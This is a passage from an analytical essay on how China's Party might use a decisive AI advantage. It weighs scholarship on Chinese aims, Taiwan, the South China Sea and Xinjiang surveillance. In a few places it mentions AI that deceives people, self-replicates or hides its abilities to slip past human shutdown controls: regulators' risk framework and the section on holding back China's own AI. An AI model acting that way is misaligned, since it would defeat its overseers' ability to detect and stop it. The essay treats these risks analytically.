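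His figure for Chinese military spending, 1.7 per cent of GDP, matches the usual independent estimate but is disputed. Beijing's official budget for 2025 was about $250 billion. The Pentagon estimated actual spending in 2024 at $330 billion to $450 billion, because the official budget omits items such as some research and paramilitary forces. Some American analysts estimate about $700 billion, partly by adjusting for lower Chinese wages and prices. At the top of the Pentagon's range, China would be spending about 2.4 per cent of GDP, more than France but less than the United States. But a small share of a very large economy can still buy a strong military, and China's has paid for the world's largest navy by number of ships.

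Panickssery also says that America spends 1.2 per cent of its GDP on foreign aid. Before the cuts of 2025, aid was about a quarter of 1 per cent of GDP and roughly 1.2 per cent of the federal budget. Aid is in any case a poor measure of ambition, and so is China's tiny foreign-born population, which he cites as a sign that the country looks inward.

He is right about nuclear doctrine. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. India has made a similar promise but reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify in advance that China would keep its promise. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and expects over 1,000 by 2030. A larger arsenal is compatible with the promise, since more warheads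 would survive an enemy's first strike and could be used to retaliate. But even a sincere promise would offer little reassurance about a decisive AI advantage, because a Party that could disable its rivals with cyberattacks and drones would not need to use nuclear weapons first.

### Why China compromised over its borders

The best evidence for restraint comes from M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), he counted 23 territorial disputes between the People's Republic and its neighbours, and found that China had settled 17, often with substantial compromises. In its settlement with Tajikistan, for example, China accepted about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed. It used force in only six of the 23 disputes, according to his companion study, *Power Shifts and Escalation*.

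Fravel's explanation for China's compromises is less reassuring than the number of them. He found that Chinese leaders compromised when they felt insecure at home, particularly during ethnic unrest, because they needed their neighbours' help. After the Tibetan uprising of 1959, China settled border disputes with Burma and Nepal, whose cooperation made it easier to seal the frontier against rebels. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and unrest in Xinjiang the following year, it settled disputes with the new Central Asian states, which it wanted to deny shelter to Uyghur separatists. Fravel's *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) extends this into a theory of when China compromises and when it fights, and argues that China tends to use force when its position in a dispute is getting worse.

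If AI made the Party safe from revolt and gave it overwhelming power over its neighbours, it would lose its motive for making concessions. It would also lose its motive for fighting to stop a decline, but it could often get what it claimed just by demanding it. The Party made its past compromises while it was insecure, so it would be a mistake to expect the same generosity once that insecurity was gone.

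The disputes that remained when Fravel wrote were also the hardest: the land borders with India and Bhutan, Taiwan, the Paracel and Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls. Panickssery mentions only the Indian border as an exception.

### What Chinese leaders say

The main scholarly case for limited aims is *What Does China Want?*, an article in *International Security* by Kang, Wong and Chan (2025). They test the belief, common in Washington, that China wants to replace the United States and dominate the world. They conclude that China is a status quo power, which wants to keep its place in the existing international order, rather than a revisionist power, which wants to change that order. Johnston, in *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, had used China's conduct to defend a similar view against earlier sceptics.

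Kang and his co-authors used computer-assisted text analysis on about 12,000 articles from the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and *Qiushi*, a magazine that explains Party policy, and on hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping and other senior officials. They tracked the expressions "struggle", "the rise of the East and decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". They chose these authoritative sources because the Party uses them to tell its own members and citizens what to think.

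They report that China's aims are unambiguous, enduring and limited. Chinese leaders care about borders, sovereignty and trade, and almost all their concerns are regional. Most of these concerns predate Xi and go back to the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. The list has not grown as China has become richer, contrary to the common theory that a state's interests expand with its power.

*What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), a shorter version for *Foreign Affairs*, reports that the phrase about the rise of the East appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles, despite the attention it has received abroad. Cooperation was the dominant theme in 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States. A close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers found no wish to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone. The article also says that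 Xi's speech for the Party's centenary in 2021 mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression. This is not quite right, because Xi also promised to promote a new type of international relations and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, though he did not claim world leadership.

Kang and colleagues think that even China's global programmes serve domestic purposes. Belt and Road gave work to construction industries with too much capacity, and it helps Beijing win support for its position on Taiwan. They accept that China bullies other countries, but argue that it usually does so when it thinks someone has threatened a core interest. In a later restatement, *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2026) add that a country of China's size forces others to adjust whether or not it intends to change the world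 order.

Those who make this forecast also point to land that China does not try to recover. The Qing empire covered about 13 million square kilometres at its height, and China today covers about 9.4 million. The Party makes no claim to most of the difference, which now belongs to Mongolia, Russia and several Central Asian states. This is stronger evidence than the speeches, because China accepted these borders in signed treaties, which are harder to disown. But China needed the friendship of Russia and the Central Asian states, which may also explain its restraint.

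### Doshi's opposite reading

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also reads Party texts and finds a plan to displace the United States. In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) draws on a database of senior officials' memoirs, biographies and daily records, which he gathered from libraries, bookshops and Chinese e-commerce sites. He looks for a grand strategy, meaning a deliberate plan that coordinates military, economic and political means. To show that China has one, he requires strategic ideas in authoritative texts, institutions capable of carrying them out, and behaviour that matches them.

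Doshi argues that Chinese strategy depends mainly on how strong and threatening the Party thinks America is. After the Tiananmen massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, the Party saw the United States as its chief threat. From 1989 to 2008 it tried to blunt American power in Asia under Deng's guideline of hiding capabilities and biding time. China bought mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles to keep the American navy at a distance, and it joined regional organisations partly to stall them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Party judged America weaker and began to build its own order in Asia. It invested in aircraft carriers and overseas bases, and launched a development bank and the Belt and Road. Brexit, Donald Trump's election in 2016 and the West's poor response to the coronavirus then led the Party to extend this effort worldwide, with 2049 as the target date.

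Doshi expects an international order in which American forces have left Japan and South Korea, China has absorbed Taiwan, and its neighbours defer to it. Farther away, China would have "partial hegemony" over parts of the developing world, bases on several continents, and enough influence over international institutions to promote autocratic norms. This China is far less restrained than the one Kang and his co-authors predict. Doshi expects it to regulate other states' behaviour by threatening them, rewarding them and gaining a reputation as their rightful leader. He does not predict that Chinese officials would govern Japan or Brazil. Of the possible uses of a decisive advantage, his forecast is closest to leaving foreign rulers in office and directing their policies.

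Doshi's evidence is stronger for China's strategy in Asia than for its global strategy. The early texts tie China's caution directly to the balance of power, and its weapons purchases fit those texts well. For the global phase he relies more on general phrases, such as Xi's "great changes unseen in a century", and he acknowledges that his more sweeping images come from popular writers. Economic growth could also explain some of what he attributes to strategy, since a poor country cannot afford aircraft carriers even if it wants them.

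For predicting what China would do with overwhelming power, the main difference between the two accounts is whether its aims grow as it gets stronger. Kang and his co-authors say that China's aims stayed the same while its power multiplied, whereas Doshi says that its strategy became more ambitious each time America appeared to weaken. A decisive AI advantage would shift the balance of power enormously, so if Doshi is right, it would encourage the Party to seek much more than it does now. Panickssery concedes that a European who judged America harmless in 1895 would soon have been proved wrong.

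### The replies to Kang, Wong and Chan

*International Security* published four letters about the article in its summer 2026 issue, along with a reply from Kang and his co-authors (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Gruffydd-Jones (2026), a political scientist at the University of Kent, makes the simplest criticism. He welcomes the challenge to the consensus but objects that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and his co-authors had anticipated this objection, arguing that the words are at least what Beijing wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that leaders may not believe what they teach their citizens.

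Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms, so a search for its name misses much of the hostility. Xi's accusation in March 2023 that "Western countries led by the United States" were containing China made headlines because he so rarely named the country in that way. Speeches that name America are therefore likely to be friendlier than Chinese discourse about America as a whole. This weakens the finding about the 176 speeches, but not the evidence from border treaties.

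The letters also accept, for the sake of argument, that Beijing's goals have not changed, but point out that its tolerance of risk has risen with its capabilities. Denny Roy, of the East-West Center in Honolulu, makes a similar argument in Asia Times. He says that China has made few new claims because its old ones were already vast, but that it now enforces them harder. He also lists things that Chinese officials do but never announce, including cyberattacks, interference in foreign politics and the detention of foreigners as hostages. If officials leave out what the government already does, their silence about hegemony is weak evidence that China does not seek it.

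In *What Does China Want?*, Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, defends the article and complains that critics treat Beijing's hostile statements as sincere and its peaceful ones as lies. The writer recommends taking both seriously. He thinks Beijing intends to use coercion over a short list of core interests and otherwise live peacefully, so researchers should find out whether the list is growing. He adds that years of peaceful messages in schools and on television make it politically harder to contradict them later.

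Treating both sorts of statement alike is reasonable, but the Party's public messages probably constrain it only weakly. It spent almost three years telling citizens that its strict Covid controls were essential, then dropped them within weeks in December 2022. It can also fight without contradicting its peaceful message, because it officially calls both its 1962 war with India and its 1979 invasion of Vietnam counterattacks in self-defence. A reader of the newsletter made the related point that past empires seldom announced their ambitions either, and often spoke of protecting trade or recovering lost territory.

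Minran Liu of the University of Queensland, writing in Pearls and Irritations (*We want to know what China wants*), reports that Doshi's own letter accuses Kang and his co-authors of cherry-picking and of treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Liu asks what evidence would change the pessimists' minds. If a military build-up, anger at American deployments and fear of containment all count as signs of ambition, nothing China does could count as evidence against that ambition. Scobell and He (2026) likewise complain that Americans argue about China's capabilities and neglect its intentions. Liu's question is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who can explain every Chinese threat as a response to provocation. The two views can be made to predict different things in Taiwan and the South China Sea.

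### Taiwan

Beijing regards Taiwan's status as an unresolved issue from the Chinese civil war. The Qing dynasty took control of the island in 1683 and made it a province in the 1880s, and Japan acquired it in 1895. At the Cairo Conference of 1943, the Allies agreed to restore it to the Republic of China, whose government fled there in 1949 after losing the mainland to the Communists. Kang and colleagues conclude that the Party would want Taiwan even if it had no semiconductor factories or military value. On this view, the claim to Taiwan is not evidence of what the Party wants from countries it does not consider Chinese.

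They overstate how old the Party's claim to Taiwan is and how widely other countries accept it. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would support Taiwan's independence from Japan, as they would Korea's. The United States "acknowledges" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China but has never endorsed it, and about a dozen states still recognise the government in Taipei. Taiwan's 23 million people elect their own president and legislature, and very few of them want unification soon. Whatever the legal merits of Beijing's claim, taking the island would mean replacing a working democratic government against its people's wishes.

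Those who call China's claim to Taiwan expansionist point to what China could do with the island. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, has written that if China controlled Taiwan, it could turn next to the Philippines or Vietnam. Chinese submarines based on Taiwan's east coast would have direct access to the deep Pacific, and Chinese forces on the island would be close to Japan's southern islands and the northern Philippines.

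In 2026 Taiwan still governs itself, under President Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or peaceful unification becomes impossible. Chinese aircraft regularly cross the middle of the Taiwan Strait, which they seldom did before 2020, and in late December 2025 Chinese forces surrounded the island for live-fire exercises that rehearsed a blockade. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

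If China wants Taiwan only to complete its unification, it should be most likely to attack after a move towards formal independence and fairly patient otherwise. After unification, its military pressure on the region should ease. If it wants Taiwan as a step towards dominating the region, it should attack whenever it expects to win easily, turn the island into a forward base, and then press Japan and the Philippines to give up their American alliances. China's present conduct fits both accounts. Under both, the Party would also take Taiwan if a decisive advantage removed its fear of war, so the evidence to distinguish them would have to come from how China treated the region afterwards.

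A dispute with Japan shows how a limited claim can lead to wider demands. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law might allow its forces to fight. Beijing demanded a retraction, told its citizens not to travel to Japan and halted seafood imports, while a state-run newspaper questioned Japan's sovereignty over Okinawa. The Chinese government has not claimed Okinawa, but it used its claim to Taiwan to justify punishing another country's elected leader for what she said in her own parliament. If no country could resist its power, it could do the same to any government that disagreed about Taiwan.

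### The South China Sea

China marks its claims in the South China Sea with a nine-dash line that encloses most of it, including waters close to Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines. Kang and colleagues point out that the Party inherited this line. The previous Chinese government published it in 1948 with 11 dashes, and the Communists later removed two of them as a gesture to North Vietnam. The government in Taipei still makes much the same claim and holds the largest natural island in the Spratlys. Other claimants also build outposts in the sea, and Vietnam has rapidly enlarged its own since 2021. Kang and his co-authors see these as messy disputes left over from the collapse of empires, and argue that China's bullying does not threaten any country's existence.

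In a case brought by the Philippines, a tribunal in The Hague ruled in 2016 that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the line. Beijing rejected the ruling. By then it had built artificial islands on seven reefs, three of them with runways long enough for military aircraft. Roy thinks China's new ability to enforce the line matters more than the line's age. He fears that Beijing will gain a veto over its neighbours' policies without conquering them, which he calls Finlandization, after Finland's deference to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He also notes that China's claims have grown a little, notably in Bhutan.

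Most of the recent confrontations have been with the Philippines. In August 2025 a Chinese warship collided with a Chinese coast guard vessel while both were chasing a Philippine ship near Scarborough Shoal, which China has controlled since 2012. The next month Beijing declared a nature reserve there. The Philippines chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2026, the year by which its members and China had aimed to finish a code of conduct they have discussed for more than two decades.

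If China is only defending old claims, we should expect a much stronger China to take the disputed reefs, fish and gas but leave the coastal states' land and governments alone. It might even offer generous terms for sharing resources, as Kang and colleagues think possible. If it is expanding, we should expect it to use its control of the sea to decide which foreign navies may enter, which companies may drill, and which alliances its neighbours may keep. China has already objected to oil and gas projects that Vietnam and Malaysia run with foreign companies in waters those countries regard as their own. These objections are an early form of control over other governments' decisions, but a defender of the restraint forecast can still treat them as part of an old dispute because China claims the areas involved. A demand that Malaysia or Vietnam change policies unrelated to any Chinese claim would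 be much harder to explain that way.

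## The forecast that the Party would put its own survival first

Kang and Doshi disagree about how far China's ambitions reach. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss (2019), in *A World Safe for Autocracy*, starts from what the Party needs to keep ruling China. She argues that Beijing has not tried to export revolution or topple democracies since Mao's time, and that its conduct abroad mostly reflects its leaders' wish to secure their own position. On this view, the Party puts its own survival first and cares how other countries behave mainly because they can help or endanger its rule.

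This forecast is less specific than the other two, because a government that fears for its survival might hold back its own AI or try to stop everyone else's.

### Survival as the first aim

Some of Weiss's best evidence comes from the United Nations. In 2011 China voted for sanctions on Libya and for referring its dictator, Muammar Gaddafi, to the International Criminal Court. It then let through the resolution that authorised military intervention, which ended in Gaddafi's violent overthrow. During the Syrian civil war that followed, China used its veto only against resolutions it thought might lead outsiders to remove the government by force. If the Party wanted to help dictators as such, it would have protected Gaddafi. It seems instead to have been alarmed by the precedent of outsiders overthrowing a government.

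In a later seminar, described in APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, Weiss named sovereignty, security and development as the three pillars of the Party's legitimacy since the late 1970s. These often conflict. For example, China has limited its support for Russia's war in Ukraine because solidarity between autocracies matters less to it than avoiding secondary sanctions, which punish third parties for dealing with a sanctioned country.

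Putting survival first does not always make the Party cautious. Weiss found that the more an issue matters to the Party's standing at home, the harder it is for leaders to give way, and the more likely foreign pressure is to backfire. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, Chinese social media users called on the army to shoot down her plane. A leadership that worries about looking weak at home could start a war over Taiwan.

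Beijing's own documents support the ranking. *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), a white paper on national security from China's State Council Information Office, has a section on the principle of putting political security first. The paper's list of tasks begins with safeguarding the Party's ruling position and the socialist system. Economic development comes third, territory and maritime rights fourth, and the safety of emerging fields fifth.

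Victor Shih, who studies China's political elite at the University of California San Diego, makes a stronger claim. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, that the Party protects its power even when its survival is not at stake. It might reject a policy that would save lives and leave it safely in office if that policy also made scientists more independent or loosened its hold on the banks. Shih's account gives little reason to expect the Party to relax once it was safe, though someone who accepted only Weiss's might expect it to.

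Other scholars think Weiss underrates ideology. Edel and Shullman (2021), in *How China Exports Authoritarianism*, point to a speech in which Xi told senior officials to spread the story of the Party's success abroad. Michael Beckley and Hal Brands, in a passage quoted by the John Locke Foundation, write that China's rulers sincerely believe in autocracy and see it as more than a means of control. Weiss can answer with Xi's 2017 promise to foreign leaders that China would not export its model or ask others to copy it, so, as with Kang and Doshi, quotations do not settle the disagreement.

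A bigger weakness is that almost any policy can be explained as self-preservation after the event. An analyst can attribute China's concessions to the Party's need for quiet borders and its threats to a need for nationalist approval. The thesis is informative only where it predicts something the alternatives do not. It does so in the Libyan and Ukrainian cases, where China would have made different decisions if it had been crusading for autocracy.

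Foot (2021), a scholar of international relations, describes the wider dispute as being over whether Beijing wants to make the world safe for autocracy, which is a defensive aim, or to leave liberal democracies less room, which is an offensive one. These aims lead to noticeably different policies when the Party has ordinary amounts of power, but they would be harder to tell apart if it could remove any threat it chose.

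### What Chinese officials fear from AI

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an unusually detailed account of AI's dangers on 13 September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), his chief worry was that "hostile forces" would wage "cognitive warfare", using deepfakes, machine-written text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. Cowhig, who translated the essay, explains in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) that AI can now produce varied, persuasive posts that seem human, cheaply enough to flood a country with them.

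Chen also worried about espionage and about AI that finds and exploits flaws in computer systems. He warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology and monopolise industry standards. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he never mentioned human extinction.

These are mostly things that people might do to the Party with AI. Censorship, better cybersecurity and stronger Chinese models would all help against them, and none requires slower research. Chen wants innovation to be "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". His job may explain part of his ranking, because his ministry exists to catch spies and subversives. But others share his concern. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reported that Xi chaired a meeting in May 2023 that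 called for safeguarding political security and tighter security governance of AI.

The fear that AI itself might escape control appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese regulators update every year. In the 2025 edition, Mint reports, the cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, "autonomously acquire external resources, replicate itself" and compete with humans for control. The 2026 edition, which came out the day after Chen's essay, notes that AI is increasingly able to deceive people and adds separate categories for AI agents, robots and other physical AI, and autonomous cyberattacks.

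The framework is not law and sets no deadlines. It still has some force because the regulator uses its categories when it assesses and registers AI services, according to the Korean analysis *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (OhmyNews, 2026). An agent that can operate other software faces much stricter review than a program that only writes text. Chinese regulators have therefore recognised loss of control in writing and given companies some reason to prepare for it, but they have not told anyone to stop making models more capable.

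### Whether Beijing wants superintelligence

China's main AI policy is to spread the technology through the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a Russian column on the Party and AI. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. RAND found that Beijing wanted AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. The government's AI fund for start-ups held $8.2 billion, whereas OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $100 billion to $500 billion on one American data-centre project.

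Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale, attributes these figures to a difference in outlook. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, he writes that American elites fixate on AGI, while Chinese elites treat AI as a tool like any other and expect the Party to be responsible for its effects on society. He adds that *tongyong*, the Chinese word for "general" in AGI, suggests something in wide use. This makes official statements ambiguous. When the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong* AI in April 2023, it could have meant either human-level AI or merely versatile AI.

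The companies are more ambitious than the government, but they have had their own reasons for caution. At AGI-Next, a Beijing summit in January 2026, the Tencent researcher Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, said that people in China still preferred safer problems, which others had already shown to be solvable. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) also quotes him on the shortage of computing power. Z.AI, with its plan for self-improving AI, is a clear exception and has since raised $5 billion. Its co-founder Tang Jie has promised to spend billions on understanding how models make decisions, but he also thinks debates about safety may be premature until someone builds true AGI.

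Beijing's response to Anthropic's flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, may be a better guide to its future behavior than its plans are. Officials reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match the model, and in August Z.AI said it had done so. The government had shown little interest in an abstract race to AGI, but it moved quickly once an American company had a capability that threatened Chinese systems. It would be reasonable to expect the same response if Beijing came to believe that the Americans were close to superintelligence.

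### Holding back its own AI

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, thinks the Party's attachment to power is a reason for hope. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he argued that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of a race would lose power to its own machines. A government that understood this would restrain its companies out of self-interest, even if it distrusted its rival. The Party has never tolerated a domestic organisation strong enough to challenge it, and a superintelligence would be stronger than any such organisation.

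Elon Musk says he made this argument to senior officials in Beijing in 2023, telling them that a superintelligence would run China in the Party's place. He suggested that they took it seriously and that regulation would follow. China did issue rules for generative AI that July, but it had published a draft in April, several weeks before his visit, and the rules dealt largely with content and data. Musk's account is therefore weak evidence that the leadership accepts Tegmark's reasoning.

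Shih makes a similar prediction from what he knows of Chinese politics. He cites a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and technology, who said in effect that China should not go all out on AI before it knows where the brakes are. Shih thinks the Party fears that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, will use AI to usurp its power. He expects the Party to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of shutting the AI down if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can already do this, although he infers it from the arrangements at China's big internet companies.

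The Party could certainly overrule an AI company, and one that defied an order to stop would not last long. In 2020 the Party suspended the share offering of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, who then largely disappeared from public view for five years.

It is less clear that the brakes would work against the danger Tegmark has in mind. Shih's example of an emergency is a model that generates material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors can remove it. An official could stop that by shutting down a public service. A research model that had learned to hide its abilities or copy itself elsewhere would be a different problem, and an official trained to look for forbidden content might not notice it. Several Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterward.

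Leaders would also have to hear about the danger in time. At the start of the Covid outbreak, local officials withheld evidence of human-to-human transmission from the central government because a panic might have disrupted important political meetings. An engineer or manager who saw a valuable model misbehave would have a similar incentive to keep quiet. The Party wants early warnings because it fears losing control, but frightened leaders often punish people who bring them bad news.

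Even if the warning arrived, Beijing might decide that falling further behind was the greater risk. Shih himself says that winning the technological competition with the United States matters a great deal to Xi personally. At a conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, then criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, in an apparent reference to American chip controls. There is no public record of Beijing stopping a Chinese training run because the model might escape control.

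The Party's handling of the internet is probably the best precedent. In the 1990s the Party recognised that the internet could help people organise against it, but it wanted the economic benefits, so it built the infrastructure and the censorship together. Bequelin notes that it never aimed for total censorship, partly because Chinese scientists needed some openness to catch up. If the Party treats AI the same way, it will keep building stronger systems while restricting who can use them and for what. Most of the burden of those restrictions would fall on Chinese citizens.

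Tegmark's argument also has limited bearing on how the Party would use a decisive advantage. If the Party stopped for fear of its own AI, it would probably never gain such an advantage. If it did gain one, it would presumably have AI that it trusted, at least enough to use. The first branch therefore matters most before an advantage, and afterwards only if the Party remained wary of the systems that gave it power. It might then keep them away from weapons and refuse to let them improve themselves, which would leave it with less power abroad than its technology allowed.

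### Stopping everyone else's AI

A slowdown inside China protects the Party only from Chinese AI. If superintelligence escaped from an American laboratory, the Party would lose power anyway, and if it stayed under American control, Washington could use it against Beijing. The more persuasive Party leaders found Tegmark's warning, the more reason they would have to stop other countries' projects as well. A decisive advantage would let them forbid those projects instead of seeking an agreement that the other countries were strong enough to refuse.

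On this argument, the Party would want to remain in power, would see AI equal to its own as the one thing that could remove it, and would have the means to prevent anyone from building such AI. The argument does not require the Party to want conquest, and its leaders could sincerely consider the policy defensive.

Beijing's past reactions to American technology give the first step some support. According to Bequelin, the Gulf War of 1991 convinced Chinese commanders that they were decades behind, and the leadership ordered them to prepare for high-tech regional wars. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance led to another push for self-sufficiency. In the 2024 article *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen called for greater technological self-reliance, better ways to counter sanctions, and more assertive efforts to advance China's security. In each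 case, though, China responded by strengthening itself. It lacked the power to disarm the United States, so we do not know whether it would have wanted to.

China has also lived for decades with American nuclear weapons that could destroy it, so the Party can tolerate a mortal threat when it has no choice. American officials considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered one in 1969. Neither government went ahead, partly because of the harm it would have suffered in a war. A decisive AI advantage would greatly reduce that harm to the attacker.

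The second step is that the Party could stop others from building equally capable AI only by controlling some part of AI development in every country. At first this control might be fairly narrow. Training the strongest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and a handful of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. A government that controlled these companies and could inspect large data centres would know about most serious projects. Other countries could keep their laws, elections and armies, much as members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections and still govern themselves.

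However, the control would probably have to grow. Researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power, so a ban that covered only the largest data centres would eventually have to cover small ones. Inspectors would need to know what scientists were working on, and someone would have to punish governments that refused to admit the inspectors.

Iraq shows how such an arrangement can expand. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors dismantled most of the country's banned weapons programmes without taking over its government. But they could never prove that nothing remained, and the United States invaded in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed. A leadership that thinks a single hidden project could end its rule would find it even harder to accept that a foreign country had complied.

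How widely the Party defines a threat matters at least as much. If it feared only superintelligence, it could leave most of foreign politics alone. But Chen put hostile opinion at the top of his list, and Weiss describes how Beijing made American Airlines, Delta and United remove references to Taiwan from their websites in 2018. A Party with inspectors in every data centre could also demand that foreign chatbots give its account of Taiwan or Tibet. Weiss thinks autocracies and democracies could coexist if both sides stopped interfering in each other's societies. But a Party with a decisive advantage could force others to stop while it continued to interfere.

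Some evidence already suggests that concern for survival can make the Party want to change the rules for everyone. Miller Center's *The Irony of China* describes an international order, largely designed by the United States, that pressed China to democratise if it wanted to keep rising. The Party escaped this choice and now tries to redesign the order in its own favour. This supports a weaker version of the second branch, in which the Party wants international rules that cannot threaten it. Policing every laboratory in the world would go much further, but a Party with irresistible power could do it without changing its aims.

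### Defence, and who commands the AI

The branch the Party followed would depend partly on whether it could feel safe behind its own defences. It could counter many of the dangers Chen describes by acting only within China. Better AI could filter foreign propaganda, fix software flaws before spies exploited them, and identify forged videos. If these were the only threats, the Party would have little need to control other countries, though it might do so for other reasons.

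A foreign superintelligence is different because nobody knows what it could invent. A defence that works against today's missiles and malware might fail against a weapon no one has thought of. The Party could rely on defence alone only if its own AI stayed far enough ahead to anticipate such weapons.

Whether the Party would need worldwide control to secure its survival depends on how AI progress works. If China's systems kept improving faster than anyone else's, its rivals would never catch up, and the Party could safely leave them alone and watch them. If progress slowed near some limit, rivals would eventually reach the same limit, and the Party would have a reason to act while it was still ahead. The runaway growth that makes a decisive advantage possible would therefore make worldwide control less necessary if the leadership trusted that growth to continue, but a cautious leadership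 might not.

The Party is also made up of people with different fears. Xi chairs the Party commission on cyberspace, which Shih expects to handle advanced AI because the leadership sees AI mainly as a security matter. Shih names Ding as head of that commission's office, but this seems to be a mistake, since Zhuang Rongwen held the post when Shih spoke. Ding does run the Central Science and Technology Commission, and Shih ranks him among the best people in the Politburo to oversee AI. If an AI programme needed most of the country's chips and a lot of electricity, Xi would have to make economic officials share authority over it or give Ding unusual powers.

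These arrangements could affect how the Party used its advantage. Chen's ministry looks for enemies and would probably find more with better tools. Economic officials have reason to value foreign markets and might rather sell AI abroad than stop others from making it. In Weiss's terms, AI may be central to the Party's rule but still contested within the Party, like climate or trade policy. That would leave more room for compromise than there is over Taiwan.

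Xi could overrule them all. Shih says that Politburo members once had some autonomy in their own fields but now risk being purged if they stall. In the small groups where Xi makes most decisions, nearly everyone else is junior to him, and nobody openly disagrees. The priority might then be to secure Xi's own rule more than the Party's.

Xi has good reason to keep such a powerful AI from his colleagues. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission whom Xi himself had promoted. A leader who could not trust his own generals might confine the AI to a few loyal technicians and use it first to watch the Party. That would delay its use abroad, but it would also leave one man to decide whether to live with foreign AI or suppress it, with nobody able to tell him if he was exaggerating the danger.

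## Xinjiang and Hong Kong as evidence

If the Party would use a decisive advantage mainly against threats to its rule, its main targets would depend on what it counts as a threat. Xinjiang and Hong Kong are the best evidence on this question, because in both places the Party faced opposition that it had the power to crush. They are also the cases pessimists cite most.

### What happened in Xinjiang

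Xinjiang, a region in China's far northwest, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Riots in its capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them from China's Han majority. In May 2014, attackers killed 39 people at a street market in the city. The government responded with a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism".

The repression became much harsher after Chen Quanguo, who had led the Party in Tibet, took over Xinjiang in August 2016. From the spring of 2017, police sent huge numbers of people to "political education" camps without trial. Inmates had to study Mandarin and Party doctrine and give up religious habits, and many former inmates describe beatings and torture. Outside the camps, officials restricted worship, demolished mosques and enforced birth limits far more strictly.

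To decide whom to investigate, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system that combined records about everyone in the region. Outsiders know about it largely through a mobile app that connected officials to it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a German security company, to take it apart. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the system worked roughly like this:

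1. Cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones supplied data automatically. Officials added more during home visits, including people's height and blood type. The system linked all of it to each person's national identity number.
2. The software checked the records against rules about normal behaviour. It looked for people who used too much electricity, stayed abroad too long or drove a car registered to someone else, and for phones that had dropped off the network.
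3. When someone broke a rule, the system sent an "investigative mission" to an official's phone.
4. The official questioned the person or their relatives and often searched their phones. He then chose an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use, the options included new appliances, renovation work and "no explanation". He also recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation.
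5. Police acted on the result. When the system recognised a wanted person at a checkpoint, it instructed officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an immediate arrest. It also helped to produce lists of people for officials to consider for detention.

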